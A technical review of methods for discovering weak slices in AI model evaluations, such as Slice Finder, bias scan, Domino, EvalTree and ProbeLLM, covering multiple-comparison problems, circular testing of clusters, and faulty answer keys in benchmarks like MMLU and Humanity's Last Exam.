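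Alpha-investing limits the marginal false discovery rate, which is roughly the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of discoveries. The ordinary false discovery rate is the expected proportion of discoveries that are false alarms, and *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) points out that alpha-investing doesn't generally control it. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) proved that a broad class of similar rules does control it when the p-values are independent. Slice Finder's slices overlap, so their p-values aren't independent.

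The effect-size threshold leaves a more serious gap, because Slice Finder applied it to the same results before any significance test and deducted nothing from the budget for doing so. In the 400-prompt test, the worst category has an effect size of 0.43 and the next two have 0.30. Chung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in several experiments. At that threshold, only the worst category would reach the significance test, so the program would count one category against the budget after examining 20.

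Welch's test gives the worst category a p-value of about 0.07, just above the first test's significance level of 0.045. With six failures instead of five, the p-value would be about 0.03 and the program would report a weakness. A system with no weak spot has a category with six or more failures in about 20% of tests, so the false-alarm rate would be about four times the intended 5%. This excess matters less for larger slices, because chance would rarely produce an effect size of 0.4 even in a slice of 94 people.

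### AutoSlicer

*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) spread a similar search across many computers and extended it to performance measures that aren't simple averages. It combined up to three attributes, estimated the uncertainty of each slice's result by resampling the data 20 times, and flagged every slice with a p-value below 0.01. The paper describes no correction for the number of tests.

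An exhaustive search of 3,621 electricity records covered 30,000 slices and flagged 317. The same kind of search on 3,918 census records covered 63,861 slices and flagged 303. At a 1% threshold, chance alone could produce up to about 300 flagged slices in the electricity data and 640 in the census data. The comparison is rough because the slices overlap and the program dropped any flagged slice that lay inside another. Still, the counts give no reason to think most of the flagged slices were real weaknesses.

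AutoSlicer could also save computing time by examining the most promising slices first, which it formed by adding another attribute to the slices that had come closest to significance. On the electricity data, this order found 90% of the significant slices within the first 14,000 candidates, while other orders needed around 20,000. But a slice whose failure rate is high by chance usually has some subsets with high rates too, so this order also reaches false alarms sooner.

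### Bias scan

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, had already accounted for the whole search at once. Their bias scan looked for the group in which a model's predicted probabilities were most wrong. It took a table of attributes, a yes-or-no outcome y for each item, and the predicted probability p̂ of a "yes". In an AI evaluation, p̂ could be the probability of failure that IRT predicts from the system's ability and the item's difficulty, so the scan would look for failures that difficulty doesn't explain.

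The scan gave each group S a score:

score(S) = max over q of [log(q) × Σy − Σ log(1 − p̂ + qp̂)]

The sums run over the items in the group, and q is the factor by which the group's true odds differ from the predicted odds. The score is high when some other value of q makes the actual outcomes much more likely than q = 1 does.

A group can include any set of values for each attribute, such as "Germany, France or Spain". The scan takes one attribute at a time and finds the set of values with the best score, holding the other attributes fixed. It repeats this until the score stops rising. An attribute with 20 values has more than a million possible sets, but a mathematical property of the score lets the program find the best one in time proportional to the number of values. The result may not be the best group overall, so the scan restarts from several random points, as *Insufficiently Justified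 Disparate Impact* (2023) explains.

Zhang and Neill tested whether the best score was surprising by simulating new outcomes from the predicted probabilities, as if the predictions were correct everywhere. They compared the best score in the real data with the best scores that the search found in the simulated data. A more flexible search finds higher scores in the simulations too, so the real score must be higher to count as surprising.

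In the 400-prompt test, with a predicted failure rate of 10% for every prompt, the scan would combine the six categories with at least three failures into one group with 22 failures in 120 prompts, or 18%. If a team had named that group in advance, the p-value would be 0.004. But the failure counts in the 20 categories are almost exactly what chance would produce, so a typical simulation would yield a group about as extreme, and the calibrated result would not be significant.

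The simulations protect against chance findings, but the scan can still return incoherent groups. Zhang and Neill applied it to COMPAS, a program that rates how likely US defendants are to reoffend on a scale of 1 to 10. After they adjusted the predictions for prior offenses, one significant group (p = 0.035) consisted of 202 women whose original offense was a misdemeanor and whose risk score was 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason why the predictions would be wrong for women with those scores but right for women with scores of 4 or 5. The scan returned this group even though Zhang and Neill had used its optional penalty for complicated groups.

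### Images and text without attributes

Photographs and prompts often have no attributes to combine. Methods for such data represent each item by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for items with similar content. They then look for groups of items with similar embeddings in which failures are common.

Domino, from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, was an influential early example. It used models such as CLIP, which embed images and text in the same space, and then grouped the images with a mixture model. This assumes that the data come from several overlapping clusters and chooses the clusters that make the data most probable. Domino's version maximized

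Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where j is a cluster, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the label the classifier gave it. If γ is zero, this is ordinary clustering by content. As γ rises, the clusters depend more on the type of error, so that false positives, for example, tend to end up together.

To describe a cluster, Domino averaged its embeddings and subtracted the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. It then returned the phrase from a long list that most closely matched the result. For a cluster of misclassified cars, it might return "at night".

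Eyuboglu and colleagues defined the task on the assumption that the classifier has weak slices. That suits a benchmark with planted weaknesses, but a method can meet the definition even if it has no way to report that a classifier has no weak slices. Domino returned a fixed number of clusters with a phrase for each, and did not test whether a cluster's failure rate could be due to chance.

Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot searched one class of images at a time. It reduced the classifier's internal representation of each image to two dimensions and added the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then grouped the images into clusters with a mixture model, using a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters, and ranked the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

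This ranking favors large clusters with high failure rates, but it doesn't measure the evidence that a cluster is unusually weak. The worst category in the 400-prompt test would score 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. A cluster of 200 prompts with an average failure rate of 10% would score 0.10 × 20 = 2 and rank above it.

A more recent method makes coherence part of what the search maximizes. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each item to its nearest neighbors in the embedding space, and count a slice as coherent if its items have many links to each other. Their algorithm gives each item a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximizes

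Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on item i and qᵢⱼ is 1 if item j is among the nearest neighbors of item i, and 0 otherwise. The user sets λ, which controls how much coherence counts, and the maximum size of the slice. The items with the highest weights form the slice. To find another, the user removes those items and runs the algorithm again.

Because the algorithm uses losses instead of predicted labels, it also applies to tasks other than classification. But it has no significance test, and it returns a slice of the chosen size whether or not a weakness exists. If a team asked for 20 of the 400 prompts and set λ to zero, it would get 20 of the 40 failures, with a failure rate of 100%. With a higher λ, the algorithm accepts some passes to get prompts that are more alike. The slice then looks more like a real weakness, but its failure rate still results from searching for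 failures.

The user's settings therefore greatly affect what these methods report. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that the number of slices strongly affects their quality and that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that a fixed error-rate threshold is unreliable too. Its method starts with a verbal hypothesis about what causes errors, scores how well each item matches it, and keeps the hypothesis only if errors become steadily more common as the match gets stronger. This pattern is less likely to arise by chance than a single group with a high error rate, although a search through enough hypotheses would eventually find it in noise.

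### EvalTree

Language models have made it possible to sort text by the skill it tests. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, start with a benchmark and a model's result on each item, and produce a list of weaknesses in plain language. Their method first builds a tree of skills:

1. A language model writes a short description of the capability that each item requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
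2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm, K-means, divides the items into groups with similar descriptions, then divides each group again until every branch ends in a single item. At each step, the program tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates the items best.
4. A language model writes a description for each group by summarizing the descriptions below it.

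EvalTree then works down from the top of the tree. At each group, or node, it uses a binomial test to check whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a user-chosen threshold τ. It reports the node as a weakness if accuracy is significantly below τ both there and in every group directly below it that has enough items. The second condition stops EvalTree from reporting "algebra" when the model is bad only at abstract algebra. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of problems on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on using trigonometry to analyze geometric figures.

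The tree depends only on the items, not on which ones the model failed, so chance failures can't change the boundaries between groups. This is an important advantage over clustering methods that use the errors to draw the groups. But a tree still involves many tests, since a balanced tree that halves 400 prompts at each step has 31 nodes with at least 20 prompts.

Zeng and colleagues state that they don't correct for multiple comparisons and that users can account for them when choosing τ. This partly works. Suppose a team sets τ at 90%, the overall pass rate in the 400-prompt test. A node with 20 prompts and five failures would pass the binomial test. Lowering τ to 85% would raise the minimum to seven failures, as would a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

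However, lowering τ limits the search to worse weaknesses, instead of requiring stronger evidence of the same weakness as a correction would. If the system fails 14% of items in one large node and 8% elsewhere, a threshold of 85% will miss the difference no matter how many items the team tests. It would be better to leave τ alone and repeatedly shuffle the results across the fixed tree, recording the smallest p-value each time.

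Even a perfect correction would not rule out other explanations. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on a node about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of the requests in that node were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, so the low ranking reflected the voters' preferences.

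### ProbeLLM

EvalTree can find weaknesses only among the questions in a benchmark. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes new questions as it goes. It starts with a few questions from an existing benchmark, then alternates between "Macro" search, which writes questions on topics it hasn't covered, and "Micro" search, which writes variations on a question it has already asked.

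The program keeps every question in a tree, with each new question attached to the one it came from. To decide where to continue, it gives each candidate v below a question u the score

E(v)/N(v) + β√(log N(u)/N(v))

where N is the number of times the program has continued from that point and E is the number of those attempts that produced a failure. The first term favors parts of the tree where the model often fails, and the second favors parts that the program has rarely tried. The user sets β to balance the two.

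The language model that writes the questions can search the web and run code to work out the correct answers, which reduces the risk of counting a bad answer key as a failure of the system. A language model then describes the error in each failure, and the HDBSCAN algorithm groups failures with similar questions and errors. For each group, a language model reads a few typical failures, some borderline failures, and the most similar questions that the system got right, and writes a description of the "failure mode". The questions that the system got right help show where the problem stops.

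Huang and colleagues describe no test of whether a group of failures could be due to chance, and their method makes such groups likely. The program asks more questions where it has already found failures, then clusters only the failures. Suppose a model fails 40% of questions on every topic, and the search writes 50 questions about nuclear physics and 10 about each of five other topics. It will find about 20 failures in nuclear physics and four in each of the others. Nuclear physics will look like a failure mode, even though the model is no worse at it than at the other topics. This is the base-rate fallacy again, caused here by the search writing more questions about one topic.

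The same problem affects comparisons between models. Across 12 models, those with higher error rates had more failure clusters (a correlation of 0.864). Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways. But a model that fails more questions gives the clustering algorithm more failures to group, so general failure could produce the same correlation. Users could check this by also assigning the questions each model answered correctly to the clusters and comparing failure rates. Those rates would still be biased because the search favors areas with failures, so a fair comparison would need new questions.

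### How many slices a search can consider

The methods differ greatly in how many slices they could return. Suppose the testers label each of the 400 prompts with four attributes, such as language, length, tone and format, with five possible values each. The last column of the table below shows how many failures a slice of 20 prompts would need to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for every possible slice, if the overall failure rate is 10%.

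| What the search can return | Possible slices | Failures needed in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 named categories | 20 | 7 |
| Any combination of single values (Slice Finder) | 1,295 | 10 |
| Any combination of sets of values (bias scan) | 923,521 | 13 |
| Any 20 of the 400 prompts (manifold compactness with λ = 0) | about 3 × 10³³ | Even 20 would not be enough |

The first large number is 6⁴ − 1, because each attribute can take one of its five values or be left out. The second is 31⁴, because each attribute's five values form 31 non-empty sets. Because many slices overlap, shuffling or simulation would give lower thresholds, but the thresholds would stay in the same order.

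A larger search can find weaknesses that a smaller one would miss. The errors in the face-analysis audit were concentrated among darker-skinned women, a group that a search examines only if it combines skin type with gender. But each additional slice could also have a high failure rate by chance. With the four attributes above, there are 150 slices that combine two values, with about 16 prompts each. If the system fails 10% of prompts everywhere, we should expect two or three of these slices to have failure rates of 31% or more. It would be easy to mistake them for real weaknesses, because a description like "long prompts in Spanish" sounds plausible.

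Repantis and colleagues found a group of this kind with SliceLine, another program that searches combinations of attributes. A model failed 51% of 115 questions about long documents, but it failed 93% of the questions in a group defined by a relatively short document, a question that shared many words with it, and few names. That may be a real weakness, but a search through many combinations of attributes would probably find some group far above 51% even if there were no real weakness.

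The table below orders the methods by the kind of data they search. Only bias scan calibrates its best result against the whole search.

| Method | Input | Search | Guard against false finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias scan (2016) | Attributes, outcomes and predicted probabilities | Best set of values for one attribute at a time | Compares the best score with those from simulated data |
| Slice Finder (2018) | Attributes and losses | Combinations of values, simplest first | Minimum effect size, Welch's test and alpha-investing |
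| AutoSlicer (2022) | Attributes and any performance measure | Combinations of up to three values | Significance test at 1%, uncorrected |
| Domino (2022) | Embeddings, labels and predictions | Clustering by content and type of error | No significance test |
| PlaneSpot (2022) | The classifier's internal representation and confidence | Clustering on a two-dimensional map | No significance test |
| Manifold compactness (2025) | Embeddings and losses | Optimization for high loss and many links | No significance test |
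| EvalTree (2025) | Items and results | Tests at each node of a tree of skills | Binomial tests, uncorrected, on a tree built without the results |
| ProbeLLM (2026) | Starting questions and access to the model | New questions near past failures, then clustering of failures | Answers checked with tools, but no significance test |

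## How often discovered slices hold up

A slice discovery method can miss a real weakness, or it can return a slice where the system isn't weak. Researchers measure misses by planting weaknesses in a model and checking whether a method finds them. To measure false finds, they need to check whether the system is also weak on other items that fit the slice's description.

### Tests with planted weaknesses

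Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a classifier trained on it and a known weak slice. To create the weak slice, they changed the training data by making a subgroup rare, mislabelling up to 30% of the subgroup, or linking the correct answer to something else in the picture so that the classifier would learn the wrong cue. They kept a case only if the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower in the slice. Most cases used everyday photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity.

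Domino, the best method tested, found the planted slice in 36% of cases, about 12 points more than earlier methods, but it still missed a known weakness most of the time. On photographs, it ranked the slice's correct name first among thousands of candidate phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the slice was made.

The benchmark scored only the returned slice that best matched the planted one. A method lost nothing by also returning meaningless slices, so the benchmark doesn't show how many of Domino's slices were wrong. Some planted slices were also easy to find without recognizing what their images had in common. On photographs with a misleading cue, Domino did worse than a baseline that sorted images using only their correct and predicted labels.

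Plumb and colleagues also measured false discoveries. For their SpotCheck benchmark, they generated pictures of simple shapes and trained 100 classifiers to detect squares. They planted one to three weaknesses in each classifier by deliberately mislabeling training pictures that had certain combinations of features. A returned slice counted as correct if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to a planted weakness, and a weakness counted as discovered if the correct slices covered at least 80% of it. They then repeated the experiment on photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

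| Method | Weaknesses discovered, synthetic pictures | False discovery rate, synthetic pictures | Weaknesses discovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method found far fewer weaknesses in the photograph classifiers, despite the looser thresholds. There is no false discovery rate for photographs, because those classifiers could have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a slice that matched one would be wrongly counted as a false discovery.

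I don't expect the low false discovery rates to carry over to ordinary evaluations. The classifiers failed on nearly every picture in a planted weakness and about 1% of the others, so there were few stray failures to form a false cluster. In the 400-prompt test, by contrast, the suspicious category fails 25% of the time and the rest 9%. The rates also leave out any classifier for which a method discovered nothing. Since every classifier had at least one planted weakness, the experiment can't measure how often a method reports a weakness in a system that has none.

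Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree with a noisier design. They chose 10 weaknesses for a math benchmark and 10 for a set of real chatbot requests, then simulated results in which a model did worse, on average, on items that tested those weaknesses. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that test a planted weakness) with recall (the share of items testing a planted weakness that the method flagged). For most lengths of the weakness list, EvalTree scored higher than the best result of either alternative method. One alternative, TextDiff, shows a language model 50 failures and 50 successes and asks it to identify the weaknesses. Every simulated model had ten weaknesses, so this test also leaves out systems with no weak spot.

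Planted weaknesses also differ from natural ones in ways that probably make them easier to find. Researchers can plant only weaknesses they can define with existing labels, while natural ones may be milder or hard to put into words. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether weaknesses created by mislabelling resemble natural ones.

### A test with people and natural errors

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested slices from a model with no planted weaknesses. The researchers trained an image classifier to recognize objects in everyday photographs and collected those in which it missed airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied 20 slices. As a baseline, the researchers made 20 more by drawing at random from the photographs with missed objects.

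The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, participants looked at up to 20 photographs, described the group where the model seemed to be weak, and marked the photographs that fitted their description. This produced 180 hypotheses, including one that the model often misses broccoli on pizza.

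To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that resembled the description, then confirmed by eye which ones matched. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They called a hypothesis correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the same object.

By that standard, 73% of hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. People shown random errors were still right about a third of the time, perhaps partly because a group with a high failure rate accounts for more than its share of the errors, even in a random sample.

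The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs for the check. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest. The model recognized 88% of the broccoli in the photographs CLIP ranked as most typical, but only 58% of all the broccoli. The researchers therefore tried two alternatives. Both compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object, but the second searched for photographs that fitted the description better than they fitted the object's name alone.

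| Slices shown | Main check | Compared with all photographs | Compared with all, different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The ranking of the three sources is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages. The checks may also somewhat overstate how often slices hold up, because the matching photographs came from the same collection as the slices and could include the failures that suggested the hypothesis.

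Coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Participants matched about 13 of 20 photographs to their descriptions for both discovery methods and about 9 for random errors, so the methods produced more coherent slices. But among the methods' hypotheses, the correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was only 0.06. Of the hypotheses with at least 15 matching photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

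People also disagreed about what a slice showed. Three people described each of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices and all different for 30%. A report that treats one person's description of a weakness as definitive leaves out this uncertainty.

### Picking the failures out of a group

Johnson and colleagues suggest that slices mislead people because the methods look for high error rates. A method can produce a slice with a high error rate by picking out a group's failures, as in the example of zebras with people, even when the group as a whole has no higher an error rate than any other.

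Suppose a model looks for a stop sign in each of 1,000 photographs, 200 of them taken in snow, and misses 10% of the signs in any weather. It will miss 20 signs in snow and 80 in the other photographs. A discovery method then returns a slice of 20 snowy photographs, and the model missed the sign in 16 of them.

| Photographs | Misses | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, in the slice | 16 | 20 | 80% |
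| Snow, left out | 4 | 180 | 2% |
| All snow | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| No snow | 80 | 800 | 10% |

Every photo in the slice was taken in snow, but so were the 180 that the method left out. The slice's coherence therefore can't establish that the model is bad at photos in snow, although a viewer would reasonably conclude that it is.

We can calculate the size of the distortion. If a method includes a share s of a group's failures and a share t of its successes, then

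odds of failure in the slice = odds of failure in the group × s/t

In the example, s is 16/20 and t is 4/180, so the ratio is 36. The true odds of failure are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 36 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is a failure rate of 80% in the slice. The slice's failure rate is accurate only if the method is equally likely to include failures and successes.

SemSlicer, which Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, is designed to achieve that equality by finding every member of a group. The user names a criterion, such as "related to Muslims", and a language model labels every item in the dataset as fitting it or not, without information about whether the system failed. In the snow example, SemSlicer would return all 200 snowy photographs, and the apparent weakness would disappear. It can also find items that a keyword search would miss, such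 as a comment about Turkey that never mentions Islam.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 known slices of four text datasets. Its best fully automatic version averaged an F1 of 71.6%, ranging from 30% for comments about men to 97% for book reviews. On the dataset where it did worst, the researchers inspected 40 items that it had apparently included by mistake, and judged that the human labellers had wrongly left out 24 of them.

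They then looked for slices where a model was significantly less accurate than on the whole dataset. With the correct labels, 7 of the 26 slices qualified. With SemSlicer's labels, the same seven did, plus one false alarm. The labels were therefore good enough to reproduce the result, but this doesn't show that all seven weaknesses were real. Running 26 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm if no slice were weak, and the researchers describe no correction for this. Any chance result in a correctly labeled slice would also tend to recur in SemSlicer's version of that slice.

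The extra false alarm, on the slice about gay people in a hate-speech test, shows how labelling errors can make a model look weak on a slice. The model's accuracy on this slice was 70.6% with the correct labels and 63.8% with SemSlicer's. A plausible explanation is that SemSlicer wrongly included comments about transgender people, on which the model's accuracy was 53.3%. If SemSlicer had found every comment about gay people and added every comment about transgender people, its F1 would have been about 70% and the slice's accuracy about 63%, both close to the reported figures.

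Random labelling errors are less dangerous because they usually make a real weakness look smaller. If a quarter of the items in a slice don't belong there and fail at the ordinary rate, a true gap of 16 points will appear as 12.

Labeling every prompt for a suspected pattern solves only part of the problem. If a team notices the pattern among the 40 failures in the 400-prompt test and then labels all 400 prompts for it, the failures that suggested the pattern also count as evidence for it. The team still needs to check the pattern on a fresh sample.

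### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

The same circularity affects tests of whether clusters are real. A clustering algorithm chooses groups that differ as much as possible, so an ordinary significance test on the same data will find a difference between them even if no true groups exist.

If each of the 400 prompts gets a score drawn from a single bell curve, and we split the prompts into the lower 200 and the upper 200, the two averages will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart, even though the curve has no clusters. In a standard test, that gap is about 26 standard errors.

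Shuffling the scores doesn't test whether clusters are real if the cluster labels stay fixed. When we randomly reassign the scores to the prompts but keep the two original groups, the gap between the groups typically shrinks to within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. The original gap is about 16 times that, so the clusters will seem overwhelmingly significant. For a fair comparison, we have to split the shuffled scores again in the same way. This produces exactly the same gap as the original scores, so the test no longer gives any evidence of clusters.

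Saban (2026) used the fixed-label version in *FailureScope*, which groups benchmark tasks by which models fail them. The single-turn part of the study began with 18 models' results on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed, and described each task mainly by the 18 models' results and, to a small extent, by its content. A clustering algorithm then produced 25 clusters.

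Saban measured how distinct the clusters were using the silhouette score, which compares an item's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the clusters scored only 0.12. Saban then tested whether the score could be due to chance, using a rerun that had produced 23 clusters and a score of 0.14. The test shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times, keeping the original cluster labels. The shuffled data averaged −0.085, and none of the shuffles reached 0.14.

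That result doesn't show that the clusters are real, because the algorithm fitted the labels to the real data but not to the shuffled data. If it had been rerun on the shuffled data, it would have found tidy clusters there too, and 0.14 should be compared with the scores of those clusters. Bias scan does repeat its whole search on every simulated dataset.

Saban did not recluster, explaining that 1,000 reruns would dominate the experimental budget "without changing the qualitative conclusion". The number of reruns is a fair concern, but 99 would have been enough to reach a p-value as low as 0.01. Saban also assumes that the conclusion would not change, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

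Reclustering would probably still have found more structure in the real data than in the shuffled data, because some tasks are harder than others and models tend to fail the same hard ones. Shuffling each model's results separately removes this shared difficulty along with any other pattern the models share. A significant result would therefore not show that the clusters represent different kinds of failure. To test that, the comparison data should come from simulated models with a single general ability answering tasks of varying difficulty, as in the study of Humanity's Last Exam, and the algorithm should cluster each simulated dataset from scratch.

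The underlying results also show signs of a fault. According to Saban's counts, all four leading models failed 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU and 453 of the 500 from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Models of this strength normally pass most of both tests, so a scoring error is more likely than a real weakness. These tasks make up nearly two-thirds of the data. Saban reports that knowledge questions from MMLU were clustered with code problems from MBPP and attributes this to a shared pattern of failure, but faulty scoring may have produced that pattern.

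Missing results could have added to the problem. The results table was missing 55.2% of its entries, and Saban filled each one with the model's average. Tasks missing results for many of the same models then had identical values for those models, which would make a clustering algorithm more likely to group them together.

Another of Saban's tests avoids the circularity by forming the clusters from 17 models and predicting which ones the remaining model will mostly fail. Predictions copied from the most similar model ranked a failed cluster above a passed one 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of the models. This is better evidence that failure patterns carry over between models, although a shared scoring fault would carry over too.

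### Checks on held-out items

A team can avoid much of this circularity by forming slices on one part of its data and measuring them on another. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues did this in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, a study of medical image classifiers. They fitted a simplified version of Domino to one set of images, then used it to sort a separate set into 15 groups. Among 22,281 new chest X-rays, the classifier's accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. The groups averaged about 1,500 X-rays each, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

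But a group can recur on new data without being a useful discovery. The most extreme group of skin images contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers, and the classifier was right on only 5% of them. With so few cancers to miss, nearly all its errors must have been false alarms. The clustering used the classifier's predictions as well as the images' content. In a dataset where cancer is rare, a group formed largely from "cancer" predictions will have low accuracy for almost any imperfect classifier. The group may therefore show little more than that the classifier gives too many false alarms.

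Zeng and colleagues provide some of the most direct recent evidence on whether weakness descriptions written by language models hold up on new items. They used 4,000 items from the MATH benchmark to find weaknesses and held out 1,000 for checking. For each description, a language model identified which of the 1,000 items tested that skill. Models did worse on items matching the descriptions from the authors' method, EvalTree, than on items matching those from two alternative methods. The same was true for chatbot requests, where performance was measured by how often a language model judged that people would prefer one model's answer over another's.

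These descriptions evidently carried over to new items to some extent, but the check doesn't show what share were correct. It averages over each list, so a few severe weaknesses could hide several false ones. Zeng and colleagues also plotted the lowest held-out score among all the lists of at least a given length that a method could produce. Choosing the list by its held-out score makes every method look somewhat better than it would to a user who had to choose in advance.

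In another check, EvalTree placed held-out items in its existing groups according to the skills they required. Accuracy in the groups flagged as weak was generally below the threshold the user had set, even when the new items came from a different benchmark, such as college math instead of competition problems. This supports the groups more than their descriptions, because each item's position in the tree determined its group. It also does not show whether the model was weak in those groups or the items were simply hard.

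### Rewriting the inputs

Even a description that holds on new items may be wrong about the cause of the failures. Johnson and colleagues cite Errudite, a 2019 tool for analyzing errors in language systems, as one of the few earlier attempts to check users' hypotheses. Errudite lets a user test an explanation by rewriting the inputs to change the suspected cause and rerunning the system.

Suppose 40 of the 400 prompts present the request in a spreadsheet, and the system fails 12 of them. The testers suspect the format, so they rewrite all 40 requests as ordinary prose. If the system then fails only about four, the format was probably responsible. If it still fails 12, the requests themselves are probably harder, and the spreadsheet format was a coincidence.

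The testers should rewrite the 28 prompts that the system passed as well as the 12 it failed, and rerun the originals alongside the new versions. If the system fails each of those 12 prompts on only half of its attempts, about six will pass on a second run with no change to the wording. A team that rewrote and retested only the failures would see the failures drop by about half and attribute the drop to the new format.

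## Test faults that gather in one category

The checks above assume that every recorded failure is a failure of the system. If the scoring wrongly records failures more often in one category than in the others, that category will have a higher recorded failure rate. A significance test will correctly detect the difference, but it is a mistake to attribute the difference to the system.

Suppose the system in the 400-prompt test fails 10% of prompts everywhere, but a software bug marks one in six good responses in one category as failures. The recorded failure rate there is 10% + 90% × 1/6 = 25%. In 20 prompts we expect five failures, which gives a p-value of 0.043. If the team writes 60 more prompts of the same kind and scores them with the same software, we expect 20 failures in 80, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001 and easily passes a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories. Extra prompts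 reduce noise but leave the bug's effect at 15 points, so the statistical evidence for the false finding tends to get stronger as the test grows.

### Wrong answer keys

The simplest fault of this kind is an answer key that marks a wrong option as correct. If a share e of the keys are wrong, each question has k options, and the system's own errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, a system with true accuracy p gets a score of

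(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)/(k − 1)

The second term covers questions where the key is wrong and the system chooses the same wrong option. A system that is always right never does this, so it scores 1 − e.

| Share of wrong keys | Always right | Right 80% of the time | Guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% | 25% |
| 5% | 95% | 76% | 25% |
| 18% | 82% | 67% | 25% |
| 33% | 67% | 56% | 25% |

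Wrong answer keys lower the scores of the best systems most, and don't affect the expected score of a system that guesses at random. Comparing several systems, as IRT does, therefore only partly protects against these errors. If a third of a subject's keys are wrong, true accuracies of 95% and 60% become scores of about 64% and 45%. Under the Rasch formula, most of the narrowing of this gap would appear as a special weakness of the stronger system in that subject.

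Virology in MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, is the clearest known case. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They found errors in 57 of the 100 virology questions, compared with an estimated 6.49% of questions across MMLU. The Wilson interval for virology is 47% to 66%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong option marked as correct. These were often easy questions, which suggests that something went wrong when the test's builders extracted them from a textbook. More than a fifth of the college chemistry questions were also faulty. In some, part of the question had become option A and the real option D was missing.

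Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on virology, but between 86% and 93% on the 43 sound questions. A reader of the original results would have wrongly concluded that all ten were weak in virology.

The audit is less informative about which model is best. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first in virology after the correction, but the 16th place was among a longer list of models. The difference between 93% and 86% is also only three of the 43 questions.

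Some faults don't lower scores. On professional law, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized the published answers. But a common complaint about the law questions was that they didn't name a jurisdiction, and a model that assumed US law would usually give the expected answer. Memorization is a more convincing explanation in formal logic, where the same thing happened and many of the published answers were wrong.

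### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* made the figure widely known.

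The benchmark's creators then ran their own review. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. The figure would be 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range, if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

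FutureHouse audited only chemistry and biology questions, so its figure also doesn't show that errors are concentrated in those subjects. Phan and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 15.4% across the whole benchmark, so their chemistry and biology questions were only slightly worse than average.

The way the organizers chose questions probably raised the error rate. They kept questions that leading models had failed, so a question with a wrong answer key could be kept because the models had answered it correctly. Reviewers also didn't have to check a full explanation if checking it would take more than five minutes.

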